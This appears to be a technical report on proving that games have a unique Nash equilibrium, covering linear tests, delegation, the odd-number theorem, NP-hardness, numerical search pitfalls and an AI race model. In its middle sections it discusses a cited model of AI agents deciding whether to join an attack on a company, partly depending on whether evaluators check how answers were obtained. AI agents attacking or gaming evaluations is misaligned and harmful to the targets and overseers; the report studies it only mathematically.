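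These conditions ignore equilibria in which some options go unused. The coordination game has exactly one completely mixed equilibrium and two others, just as a game can have one positive equilibrium and a zero-effort one. To prove uniqueness, a modeller also has to show that every equilibrium is completely mixed. For two players that is enough, as Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan, in *Structure of Equilibria in N-person Non-cooperative Games*, observe, and a short argument shows why:

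1. Suppose there were two completely mixed equilibria in which player 1's probabilities differed. Both sets of probabilities make player 2 indifferent.
2. Indifference is a linear condition, so every point on the line through the two sets also makes player 2 indifferent.
3. Follow the line until one of player 1's probabilities reaches zero. With player 2's strategy unchanged, this is still an equilibrium, but it isn't completely mixed, which is a contradiction.

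With three players, the indifference conditions contain products of two players' probabilities, so the second step fails. Chin and colleagues show that a three-player game with only completely mixed equilibria can have more than one equilibrium.

### Testing with a mediator

Since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, a game with only one correlated equilibrium has only one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness is often easier to prove for correlated equilibria, because the conditions on the mediator's probabilities are linear.

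For matching pennies, let p(AB) be the probability that the mediator tells player 1 to play A and player 2 to play B. Player 1 wants to match, so obeying A requires p(AA) ≥ p(AB), and obeying B requires p(BB) ≥ p(BA). Player 2 wants to differ, which requires p(BA) ≥ p(AA) and p(AB) ≥ p(BB). Together,

p(AA) ≥ p(AB) ≥ p(BB) ≥ p(BA) ≥ p(AA),

so all four equal 1/4 and the players can do nothing except toss independent fair coins.

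For larger games, a computer can do the same. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, propose solving two linear programs per profile to find the largest and smallest probabilities that any correlated equilibrium gives it. The correlated equilibrium is unique exactly when these two probabilities are equal for every profile. Viossat notes that generic two-player zero-sum games have a unique correlated equilibrium.

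The test is sufficient but not necessary, as one of Viossat's examples shows. Both players choose from options 1 to 4. If both choose from the first three, the payoffs come from a game by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player who chooses option 4 against one of the first three options gets v, and the other player gets −1. If both choose 4, both get 0. Both choosing 4 is an equilibrium for every v, and it is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

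- With v = 0.5, both players mixing equally over options 1 to 3 is another equilibrium. A search over plain choices would miss it.
- With v = 1.2, both choosing 4 is the only Nash equilibrium. But a mediator can pick at random among the six cells of the table where the choices differ. Each player then expects 1.5 from obeying and at most 1.2 from anything else.
- With v = 2, both choosing 4 is the only correlated equilibrium.

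### Delegation to an intermediary

Players may also delegate their decisions to a platform, a cartel or an AI agent. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player decides whether to delegate before hearing any recommendation, and a player who opts out commits to one fixed option. Opting out is less attractive than disobeying a known recommendation, so more schemes qualify than under correlated equilibrium. Having a unique coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a stronger property than having a unique correlated equilibrium.

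Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, characterise the finite games with this property. Let a* be a profile in which nobody randomises, and let (aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) be the profile a with player i switched to aᵢ*. Then a* is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if there are positive weights γᵢ for which

Σᵢ γᵢ (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ)) < 0 for every profile a other than a*.

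This condition is sufficient because, under any scheme that sometimes departs from a*, the weighted sum is negative on average, so at least one player would gain by always playing aᵢ*. This also excludes all other Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, even though the inequality only has to hold for pure action profiles. The weights enter the inequalities linearly, so one linear program can find them or show that none exist.

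Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate the result with two drivers on a ring road where parking costs money. An inspector starts at a random place, walks round and fines the first non-payer found, and the other then drives off. Suppose there are 12 parking places and the charge is 10. A driver who parks just beyond another non-payer on the inspector's route is fined with probability 1/12, so paying is dominant only if the fine is above 120.

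The inequality needs much less. With equal weights, the sum is 10 minus the fine if one driver doesn't pay, and 20 minus the fine if neither does, so any fine above 20 makes paying the only equilibrium. The threshold is exact, because with a fine below 20 both drivers can park at random without paying and expect to lose less than 10 each. With a fine of 30, best-response iteration can still go on forever, because if neither driver pays at the start, each keeps moving one place beyond the other's last position.

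If players choose from a continuum of actions, the inequality still proves uniqueness as long as payoffs are bounded and measurable. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg apply it to two-player contests in which the players' shares of a prize always sum to 1. In these contests, the weighted sum reduces to what each player would gain by deviating unilaterally from a*, so if a* is a strict equilibrium, it is the only equilibrium. This covers the two-player Tullock contest in which effort x counts as x^r with r between 1 and 2, where the share-function argument fails.

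The method rarely works when players randomise. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that if a unique coarse correlated equilibrium is mixed, exactly two players randomise, over two options each, in a game like matching pennies. Rock-paper-scissors has a unique correlated equilibrium but many coarse ones. For example, an intermediary can draw one of the three options with equal probability and assign it to both players, and neither gains by opting out beforehand.

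### An odd number of equilibria

Almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, all of them regular. Robert Wilson proved the odd count in 1971, and Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, gave a second proof and showed that the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero among payoff tables of a given size.

Harsanyi connects the game to a simpler one. Replace each player's payoff Uᵢ with

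(1 − t)Uᵢ + t × (the sum of the logarithms of player i's probabilities),

where t runs from 0 to 1.

1. At t = 1 only the logarithms count, and the single equilibrium has every player mixing equally over all options.
2. As t changes, the equilibria trace out curves. A curve cannot stop partway, and while t is positive it cannot reach a probability of zero, because the logarithm there is minus infinity.
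3. The curve that starts at t = 1 must therefore end at t = 0, at an equilibrium of the original game.
4. Every other equilibrium of the original game is the end of a curve that has to come back to t = 0 at a different equilibrium. These equilibria come in pairs, so the total is odd.

In the coordination game, the curve that starts at equal mixing ends at the equilibrium where both players choose A. The other two equilibria, both choosing B and the mixed one, are the ends of a second curve, which turns back at t ≈ 0.10. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard way to find one equilibrium of a two-player game, also follows a path. Von Stengel's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) shows that the two ends of such a path have opposite indices.

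The theorem is useful mainly after a search has found more than one equilibrium. If all equilibria are regular, finding two means that there is at least a third. Viossat notes a sharper version, which follows from the index, that a game with k strict equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones. Finding one equilibrium does not show whether it is unique, because one and three are both odd, unless its index is −1. An equilibrium with index −1, such as (1/3, 1/3) in the coordination game, implies at least two more.

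Even small games can have many equilibria. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) presents a game with three players and two options each that has nine equilibria, all of which persist under small payoff changes. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a result by McLennan and Berg that, in two-player games with random payoffs, the expected number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of options under certain distributions.

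A model can also be an exception to the odd count. Suppose both players get 1 if both choose A, δ if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0 there are exactly two equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B). If δ is slightly negative there is one, and if it is slightly positive there are three. Zeros and ties are common in hand-written payoff tables, so a modeller has to check that the equilibria are regular before relying on the odd count. *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) extends the theorem to large classes of games with polynomial payoffs, including several models of games on networks.

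### When uniqueness survives small changes

Payoffs in applied models are estimates, so it matters whether a unique equilibrium stays unique when they change slightly. Jansen proved in 1981 that it does in two-player games. Viossat shows that it may not with three players. In his example, which he credits to Eilon Solan, each player has two options. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose their first option, which gives each a payoff of 1, but any player could switch alone and still get 1. If we lower player 3's payoff from switching alone by any ε > 0, player 1 can play the second option with any probability up to ε/(1 + ε), and every such profile is an equilibrium.

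The equilibrium is fragile because the players' unused options do as well as the ones they use. In two-player games, a unique equilibrium never has such ties. Viossat proves that a unique correlated equilibrium never has them either, for any number of players. Viossat also proves that after any sufficiently small change in payoffs, the correlated equilibrium is still unique and the players still use the same options, so proving uniqueness through correlated equilibrium also establishes robustness.

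Uniqueness among symmetric equilibria is less robust. Viossat gives a symmetric two-player game with only one symmetric equilibrium. Arbitrarily small changes that keep the game symmetric can give it three.

A unique Nash equilibrium that is regular also survives small changes to the payoffs, because equilibria of nearby games must lie close to it, and near a regular equilibrium there is only one. Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, use this argument for n players in a ring with two options each. Players 1 to n − 1 each want to match the next player, and player n wants to differ from player 1. If anyone played one option for certain, following the players' best responses round the ring would lead to a contradiction. So everyone randomises, and indifference requires each probability to be 1/2. The derivative matrix is invertible, so this equilibrium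 is regular, and every game in some open set around this one also has exactly one equilibrium, which is completely mixed.

Orzech and Rinard then show that, for four or more players, this open set contains games with whole-number payoffs whose equilibrium probabilities cannot be written using ordinary arithmetic and roots. With four players, each probability is a root of a polynomial of degree 9, and with five the degree is 44. An equilibrium can therefore be impossible to write exactly in the usual form even when its uniqueness is easy to prove. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro outlined the proof, and Orzech and Rinard checked it and wrote it up.

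### How hard it is to decide

Gilboa and Zemel proved that deciding whether a finite game has exactly one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two players. An algorithm that decided every case in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that the problem remains NP-hard for symmetric two-player games.

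Their proof turns any logical formula into a game. The formula has n true-or-false variables and a set of clauses. Each clause lists statements, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false", and requires at least one of them to hold. Deciding whether any assignment of values meets every clause is a classic hard problem. In the game, each player can choose a statement, a variable, a clause or a special option f.

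- Both players choosing f is always an equilibrium, because any other choice against f earns −2 instead of 0.
- If an assignment meets every clause, both players can mix equally over its n statements. Each gets 1, and no option does better.
- No other equilibrium exists. If a player neglects a variable, the other gains by choosing that variable. If a player's statements fail a clause, the other gains by choosing the clause. If the two players' statements contradict each other, both do better with f.

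The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium if and only if no assignment meets the formula. The number of equilibria is the number of such assignments plus one, so counting equilibria is at least as hard as counting assignments. (The total can be even because f ties with the statements, which makes these games exceptions to the odd-number theorem.)

If someone finds a second equilibrium in a two-player game, others can quickly check that it disproves uniqueness. Gilboa and Zemel's result implies that some two-player games with a unique equilibrium have no proof of uniqueness that can be checked as quickly, unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

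These results rule out a fast test that works for every game, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. As Gilboa and Zemel stress, they concern the worst case, so a particular game may still be easy to test. The linear programs for a unique correlated equilibrium, iterated deletion, and the search for Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's weights all run in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Each proves uniqueness when it succeeds, but a game that fails the test may still have a unique Nash equilibrium. For small two-player games, a computer can also settle the question by exact enumeration.

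## What a numerical search shows and what it misses

Exact enumeration is rarely possible when players choose from a continuum or when there are many of them. Modellers then run a solver repeatedly and often report that they always found one equilibrium. Concluding from this that the equilibrium is unique takes four inferences:

- from the starting points the modeller tried to all starting points
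- from the equilibria the solver can reach to all equilibria
- from approximate solutions to exact ones
- from the parameter values the modeller tried to the whole range

Any of them can fail, even in games small enough to solve by hand.

### From some starts to all starts

The linear game with d = 2 has equilibria at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). Suppose a solver always starts at (0, 0) and lets the players update in turn, beginning with player 1. Player 1's best response to 0 is 1, player 2's best response to 1 is 0, and neither moves again. The solver returns (1, 0) however often the modeller runs it. Other ways of updating give other answers:

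| How the players update | Start | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| in turn, player 1 first | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| in turn, player 2 first | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| together, moving all the way to the best response | (0, 0) | alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| together, moving halfway to the best response | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3) |

Three of these four solvers would each support a claim of uniqueness, and each would name a different equilibrium.

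The last row matters for a common safeguard, which is to start from two opposite extremes and check that the runs agree. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) applies it to a model of about 1,200 AI agents that could join an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The paper treats the agents as a continuum, as in a mean field game, and each agent decides when to attack, if ever. The solver guesses how many agents are attacking at each moment, computes every agent's best response and updates the guess. One run started with no agents attacking and the other with all of them attacking, and the two agreed at all 4,236 combinations of parameters.

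Graber notes that this is not a uniqueness theorem and leaves uniqueness open. The headline number also overstates the evidence, because the iteration converged at only 3,454 of the points. When a run has not converged, its agreement with another run does not show that both found the same equilibrium.

In a game with strategic complements, two such runs would prove uniqueness, because every equilibrium lies between the run from the floor and the run from the ceiling. In Graber's model, an extra attacker mostly discourages others. The attackers are searching for a method that would help everyone once found, so each has more reason to wait when there are more of them. The equilibria therefore need not lie between the two runs. The linear game with d = 2 also has discouraging effects, and it passes the same test with halfway steps even though it has three equilibria.

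Graber does prove uniqueness for part of the range. If the agents think it unlikely enough that the evaluators check how they obtained their answers, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody attacks.

Random starts are better than fixed ones. Suppose the players in the linear game update in turn, with player 1 first, from starting choices drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only player 2's starting choice matters, because player 1 replaces their own on the first move. A run goes to (1, 0) if player 2's starting choice is below 1/3 and to (0, 1) if it is above. About a third of the runs therefore end at the first corner and two thirds at the second, so a handful of runs is usually enough to reach both and refute uniqueness.

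A search is more likely to miss an equilibrium that fewer starts lead to. If a share p of starts leads to an equilibrium, n independent random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 37%, and it takes about 300 starts to bring it below 5%. In the square-root game with an extra cost of 0.1, players who update in turn from random starts between 0 and 1 reach the zero-effort equilibrium only if player 2 starts below 0.0127. A hundred starts miss it with probability 28%. Drawing the starts from between 0 and 4 raises this to 73%, so a search's reliability depends on the range of starts as well as their number.

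### From reachable equilibria to all equilibria

Runs from random starts almost never end at (1/3, 1/3) in the linear game. When players update in turn, any difference between player 2's choice and 1/3 quadruples in each round. Even a run started at 1/3 is at (1, 0) after 28 rounds, because a computer stores 1/3 with an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A solver stops when choices change by less than some tolerance, so a run that starts close enough to 1/3 could stop near (1/3, 1/3) before it drifts away. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, this happens in about one random start in six million.

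The cause is the equilibrium's index of −1. At such an equilibrium, the matrix of best-response slopes has a real eigenvalue λ above 1. If all players move a fraction s of the way to their best responses, each round multiplies a small deviation along λ's eigenvector by 1 + s(λ − 1). This factor is above 1 for every positive s, so the deviation grows however small the steps are. At (1/3, 1/3), λ is 2 and the eigenvector is (1, −1), meaning one player does more and the other less. The halfway run from (0, 0) reached this equilibrium only because both players made the same choice in every round, so it had no deviation in that direction.

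The indices of regular equilibria sum to +1, so a game with k regular equilibria has (k − 1)/2 with index −1. A solver that simulates players adjusting their strategies will miss all of these unless it starts from special points, however many times it is run.

*Path-following* avoids the problem by tracing equilibria as a parameter changes, instead of adjusting players' choices at a fixed parameter value. In the square-root game with an extra cost t, the positive equilibria are symmetric, and each player's choice x satisfies √x − t = x. Writing s for √x, this becomes

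t = s − s².

The curve starts at the equilibrium (1, 1), where t = 0 and s = 1. As s falls, the cost t rises to 1/4 at s = 1/2 and then falls back to 0. The curve passes t = 0.1 twice, at x = 0.787 and x = 0.013, so tracing it finds both positive equilibria. If a modeller instead raises t in small steps and starts best-response iteration each time from the last solution, the solutions stay on the upper part of the curve until t = 1/4. Beyond that, the iteration drops to (0, 0), so this method never finds the lower part.

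Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, found the same thing in a much larger model. Two firms compete over many periods, and their costs fall with experience and rise with forgetting. The standard solver for such models, which Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire introduced in 1994, repeatedly recomputes each firm's prices and the value of each market position until they stop changing. Besanko and colleagues instead followed paths of equilibria as the rate of forgetting varied, and found up to nine equilibria for the same parameters. They also proved that the standard solver cannot converge to the equilibria on stretches where the path bends back, as the lower part of the curve does in the square-root game.

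Path-following finds only the equilibria on the paths it follows, so it would miss a separate closed loop of equilibria. Its count is therefore a minimum.

In the linear game, random starts find only the equilibria (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their indices sum to 2, but the indices of all the equilibria must sum to 1, so the search has missed an equilibrium. The fixed-start solver finds only (1, 0), which has index 1, so it passes this check even though it has missed two equilibria.

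### From approximate solutions to exact ones

Solvers return approximate equilibria, so a modeller has to decide how close two results must be to count as the same. A tolerance that is too loose merges different equilibria. In the linear game with d = 2 and returns of 1 and 1.97, the equilibria are (1, 0), (0.98, 0.01) and (0, 1.97). A program that treats results within 0.05 of each other as duplicates would merge the first two and report two equilibria instead of three.

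The approximation can also add equilibria. In an extended version of Graber's model, a large enough attack can give all agents a new capability. The runs from the two extremes then disagreed at 9.1% of the points, and Graber concludes that uniqueness fails there. But the solver divides time into hours, and whenever a second equilibrium matched the record of the incident well, it disappeared when Graber used shorter intervals. The data can also keep the search from converging. Best-response iteration converged when agents arrived and left smoothly. With the actual arrival and departure times, it ended up alternating between two profiles at a third of the points, and Graber had to slow the updates down.

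A search can be thorough and still leave the question open, as a model of risk sharing by Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games*, shows. A few institutions hold risky positions and disagree about the odds. They agree in advance to trade by the rule that would be efficient if everyone reported their beliefs honestly, and each then chooses which beliefs to report. The possible reports form an infinite-dimensional set, but Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that each equilibrium corresponds to a list z of one number per agent, with the numbers summing to zero. Each list determines a security for every agent, and it gives an equilibrium exactly when every security has a price of zero. To search for such lists, they use

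ℓ(z) = −Σᵢ Dᵢ ln(1 + pᵢ(z)/Dᵢ),

where pᵢ(z) is the price of agent i's security and Dᵢ is the total risk tolerance of the other agents. Since ln(1 + y) is at most y, and the prices sum to zero, ℓ is never negative. It is zero only at equilibria.

They prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of agents and is unique for two. For three or more, they observed a single equilibrium in every simulation, but they describe the question as open. In their example with three agents of equal risk tolerance, the plot of ℓ reaches zero once, near z = (0.14, −0.70, 0.56). They also prove that every equilibrium lies in a bounded region, and the plot covers all of it, so there is no equilibrium outside the search area.

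An equilibrium could still lie between the plotted points, in a second dip of ℓ too narrow to affect the values on either side. A continuous function that changes sign between two points must be zero somewhere between them, but this test cannot find the zeros of ℓ because ℓ is never negative. A calculation with rounding errors also cannot distinguish a dip that reaches zero from one that stops at 10⁻⁹.

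The journal version, *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2017), still claims uniqueness only for two agents, and nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample for three. *Effective risk aversion in thin risk-sharing markets* (2017) proves uniqueness, under certain conditions, for a related game in which agents submit demand schedules. As in the Tullock contest, the proof reduces the game to one equation in a single total, and one side of the equation falls as the total rises. The strategies in that game differ from those in the original game, so the result does not answer the original question.

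### From some parameters to all parameters

Multiple equilibria may exist only in a narrow range of parameters. In the linear game with d = 1.02 and a return of 1 for player 1, there are three equilibria when player 2's return is strictly between 0.98 and 1.02, and only one when it is clearly outside that range. A modeller who tries returns of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for player 2 finds one equilibrium every time. With several parameters, such regions are even easier to miss, because a grid with ten values for each of six parameters has a million points.

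The same caution applies when modellers test a uniqueness condition numerically instead of looking for equilibria. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems*, study players who each control one part of a linked system, such as a unit in a power network. Left alone, the system follows x′ = Ax, where x lists how far each part is from its target and A is a symmetric matrix. Player i chooses a number kᵢ between 0 and a cap, and pushes their own part back towards its target with force kᵢxᵢ. Their cost is

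Jᵢ = ½(1 + ρᵢkᵢ²)fᵢ,

where ρᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight on effort, K is the diagonal matrix of the players' choices and fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of (K − A)⁻¹.

Jiang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and test Rosen's derivative condition with equal weights. The condition can fail, but it held in all their tests where A had negative diagonal entries, each larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They conjecture that the equilibrium is unique for all such matrices. In a separate simulation with five players, each player's final choice differed by at most 0.03 between two runs from different starting points.

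Their proof covers two players with ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0. Effort is then free, so each player's cost falls as kᵢ rises and everyone chooses the cap, which makes uniqueness immediate. The proof gives little information about games in which effort is costly.

The pattern in the tests does not hold for all such matrices. Let A have rows (−11, 10) and (10, −11), and let ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0. When the players choose k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0, the symmetric matrix in Rosen's test, multiplied by 1,000, is

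| | k₁ | k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5.5 | −7.9 |
| Player 2 | −7.9 | 8.2 |

Its determinant is negative because 7.9² is more than 5.5 × 8.2, so the condition fails.

Tests on matrices with small entries could not have found this. With two players and ρ₂ = 0, the condition can fail only if ρ₁ times the square of A's off-diagonal entry is above 27. That product is 100 here, but at most about 0.0005 in the five-player example that Jiang and colleagues print.

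The conjecture itself is true, however, for any number of players. The proof uses a potential, and needs only that A is symmetric and negative definite (all its eigenvalues are negative):

1. By Cramer's rule, fᵢ is the determinant of K − A without row and column i, divided by the determinant of K − A. The numerator doesn't contain kᵢ. Taking logarithms of the costs, which changes no best response, shows that each player in effect chooses kᵢ to minimise the same function, Φ(k) = Σⱼ ln(1 + ρⱼkⱼ²) − ln det(K − A).
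2. The term −ln det(K − A) is strictly convex in the players' choices. Each term ln(1 + ρⱼkⱼ²) is convex as long as ρⱼkⱼ² is at most 1.
3. Best responses always stay in that range. Given the other players' choices, fᵢ = 1/(kᵢ + c) for some c > 0, and the slope of player i's log cost has the same sign as ρᵢkᵢ² + 2ρᵢkᵢc − 1. If ρᵢkᵢ² is 1 or more, this is positive, so a smaller kᵢ would be better.
4. Every equilibrium therefore lies in a region where Φ is strictly convex. Only one point there can meet the first-order conditions, so the game has exactly one equilibrium.

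Rosen's condition fails at (10, 0), but this does not matter because ρ₁k₁² is 100 there and no best response comes near that point. The tests thus supported a correct conjecture through a condition that does not hold in general.

### What a search can establish

A search can disprove uniqueness by finding two equilibria, which are usually much easier to check than to find. When the solutions are only approximate, certified methods can show that an exact equilibrium lies near each one.

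A search can also help a modeller choose which condition to try to prove. A computer can quickly calculate the game matrix J at thousands of random profiles. If Rosen's test fails at even one of them, no proof with those weights can cover the whole set of profiles. The modeller can then look for other weights, test whether J is a P-matrix or, as in the control game, find a smaller region that contains every best response. If J is symmetric, or becomes symmetric after rescaling the payoffs or taking their logarithms, a potential may exist. If the off-diagonal entries are never positive, the game has strategic complements, and two runs, one from the lowest profile and one from the highest, show whether the equilibrium is unique for given parameters.

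A search can estimate, with a known margin of error, how often it would find more than one equilibrium across a range of parameters. Suppose a modeller draws 1,000 parameter combinations at random from a stated distribution and finds only one equilibrium for each. The modeller can then be 95% confident that the same search would find more than one in less than 0.3% of that distribution (about 3 divided by the number of draws).

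The share with several equilibria could be larger, because the search may miss some equilibria. If 1% of starts lead to a second equilibrium, 100 starts will find it 63% of the time, and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If the solver cannot reach the second equilibrium at all, there is no limit. The limit also requires random draws. Graber's 4,236 points came from a grid concentrated on the beliefs for which the outcome was in doubt, so they don't give a percentage for the whole range.

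## A simulated race model, analysed by hand

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) drew policy conclusions from a numerical search of this kind in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers compete to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each buys computing power and splits it between safety and performance. The paper examines whether more expensive computing power, or a subsidy to one developer, would make a disaster less likely.

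### The model and the solver

Player i spends yᵢ units of compute on safety and zᵢ units on performance, at a price of r per unit. These produce

pᵢ = B zᵢ^β and sᵢ = A yᵢ^α pᵢ^(−θ),

where pᵢ is performance and sᵢ is safety. A and B measure productivity, α and β measure how output grows with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Player i wins a prize of 1 with probability pᵢ/(p₁ + ⋯ + pₙ), as in a Tullock contest, but only if no disaster happens. In the main version, each player avoids causing a disaster with probability sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ), independently of the others. The probability σ that nobody causes one is the product of these terms, and player i receives

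uᵢ = σpᵢ/(p₁ + ⋯ + pₙ) − (1 − σ)dᵢ − r(yᵢ + zᵢ),

where dᵢ is player i's cost from a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by best-response iteration, with all players updating at once. They note that the iteration may not converge but works well in practice. To test a claim, they picked a finite set of parameter combinations, solved the model at each, and accepted the claim if it held at all of them. One such claim is that when players are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β.

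They describe their claims as robust observations, "not strict mathematical results". In a footnote, they add that they rarely found more than one equilibrium unless payoffs were discontinuous, for example at extreme parameter values where players might prefer not to produce at all. They set those cases aside because the model does not let players enter or leave the race.

### Two identical players

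A special case is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose there are two players with independent risks, A, B, α and β all equal 1, and θ and both disaster costs are zero. One unit of compute then buys one unit of safety or performance, and player 1 receives

u₁ = [s₁/(1 + s₁)] [s₂/(1 + s₂)] [p₁/(p₁ + p₂)] − r(s₁ + p₁).

The online post *Safety and performance with competing managers* plots numerical solutions of the same model for this case. In these solutions, both players make the same choices, and safety and performance fall as r rises. The derivation below is new to this report and starts from the payoff formula.

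1. At a positive equilibrium, each player's marginal payoff from performance is zero, so σp₂/(p₁ + p₂)² = r and σp₁/(p₁ + p₂)² = r. Hence p₁ = p₂, each player wins with probability 1/2, and p = σ/(4r).
2. The marginal payoff from safety is also zero, so σ/(2sᵢ(1 + sᵢ)) = r for both players. Hence s₁ = s₂.
3. Since σ = s²/(1 + s)², the safety condition becomes 2r(1 + s)³ = s.
4. The ratio s/(1 + s)³ rises to 4/27 at s = 1/2 and then falls. The equation therefore has two positive roots when r is below 2/27 and none when r is above it.
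5. At either root, each player's payoff is s²(s − 1)/(4(1 + s)³). A player who spends nothing gets 0, so an equilibrium needs s ≥ 1. Only the larger root can satisfy this, and it does so exactly when r ≤ 1/16.

This leaves at most one candidate for a positive equilibrium. To prove that the candidate is an equilibrium, we have to show that no deviation from it is profitable, even a large change to both choices at once.

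Suppose the rival plays the larger root, with s ≥ 1, and write k for s/(1 + s). To win with probability q, a player must buy pq/(1 − q) units of performance. If kq is at most r, safety isn't worth buying and the player cannot gain. Otherwise, the best choice of safety gives a payoff of

M(q) = (√(kq) − √r)² − rpq/(1 − q).

The slope of M is k − √(rk/q) − rp/(1 − q)², which is concave in q. It therefore crosses zero at most twice, so M has at most one peak. The slope is zero at q = 1/2, and M curves downwards there when s is above 1/4, so the peak is at q = 1/2. At the peak, M equals the payoff in step 5, which is at least 0, so no deviation does better.

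The game therefore has exactly one positive equilibrium when r ≤ 1/16 and none when r > 1/16. At r = 0.05, each player chooses s ≈ 1.42 and p ≈ 1.73 and receives a payoff of about 0.015, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is 35%. For general A the cutoff is A/16, and B does not affect it. This fits the post's plots, in which raising B left safety unchanged.

When r is between 1/16 and 2/27, a solver that searches only near each player's current choice could report an equilibrium that isn't one. At r = 0.07, for example, the larger root is s ≈ 0.75. No small change from that point helps either player, but each loses about 0.007 and would do better by spending nothing.

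### The equilibrium with no spending

Both players spending nothing is also an equilibrium, at every price. If one player has zero safety, a disaster is certain, so the other cannot win anything and any spending is wasted.

In every other equilibrium, both players spend on both performance and safety. A player with no performance cannot win against a rival who has some, so they would buy no safety either, and the rival would then stop spending too. If both had safety but no performance, either could win outright by buying a tiny amount of performance. If players do not randomise, the game therefore has exactly two equilibria when r ≤ 1/16 and one when r is higher.

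The equilibrium the solver finds depends on where it starts. The table shows best-response iteration at r = 0.05, with both players starting from the same choices.

| Start (s, p) | Next rounds | End |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1.42, 1.42), (1.55, 1.76), (1.48, 1.81) | (1.42, 1.73) |
| (3, 3) | (1.52, 2.21), (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A rival with safety of 0.2 causes a disaster with probability 5/6, so the prize is not worth competing for. Starting from (3, 3), the players give up because matching the rival's performance costs too much. If one player starts at (0.2, 0.2) and the other at (1, 1), the iteration never settles, because in every round one player spends nothing and the other responds to the rival's positive choice from the previous round.

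Here the zero-effort equilibrium exists however cheap compute is, although the footnote in Jensen and colleagues associates such outcomes with extreme parameters. When θ is positive, it is less clear whether zero effort is an equilibrium, because the formula for safety divides by zero when performance is zero, and the modeller has to define safety there.

### A costly disaster allows three equilibria

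Suppose each player loses d if a disaster happens. Step 3 becomes r(1 + s)³ = (1/2 + d)s, and spending nothing is no better than the candidate exactly when s ≥ 1/(1 + 4d). When d is above 1/4, this threshold is below 1/2, so the smaller root can also be an equilibrium.

With d = 1, both roots are equilibria for every r between about 0.174 and 0.222. The table lists all the pure-strategy equilibria at r = 0.2 and shows how a slight rise in the price affects the chance of avoiding a disaster.

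| Equilibrium | s | p | No disaster, r = 0.2 | No disaster, r = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 0.28 | 0.06 | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| High | 0.87 | 0.27 | 21.5% | 18.3% |

The earlier argument about M, with one more check, shows that both positive profiles are equilibria. The check is needed because a player might now buy safety without performance to avoid the disaster. At the low equilibrium, doing so gives a payoff 0.0004 higher than spending nothing but 0.0037 lower than the equilibrium choice.

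The low equilibrium has index −1, so best-response iteration moves away from it. A solver that runs the iteration from many starting points would find at most the other two. If it rarely finds several positive equilibria, that is weak evidence that they rarely exist.

The claim about prices also fails at the low equilibrium. With θ = 0 and α/β = 1, safety should fall as compute becomes more expensive. It falls at the high equilibrium but rises at the low one. The claim can still describe what happens after players have adjusted, since they would not stay near the low equilibrium.

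Part of the claim can be proved for identical players. At any positive equilibrium in which they make the same choices, r enters the equation for s only through the factor r^(θβ − α). When θ = α/β, this factor is 1, so the price has no effect on safety. When θ is above or below α/β, the direction of the effect can depend on the equilibrium.

### When only the winner can cause a disaster

In the second version of the model, only the winner's safety matters. Player 1's payoff in the special case becomes

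u₁ = [s₁/(1 + s₁)] [p₁/(p₁ + p₂)] − r(s₁ + p₁).

The first-order conditions now allow unequal choices, but the less safe player would then lose money and do better by spending nothing. With equal choices, s = 1/√(2r) − 1, and each player's payoff is s(s − 1)/(4(1 + s)²). Spending nothing is again better unless s ≥ 1, which now means r ≤ 1/8. By the argument about M, with k = 1, these equal choices are then an equilibrium. At r = 0.05, safety rises from 1.42 to 2.16 and performance from 1.73 to 3.42.

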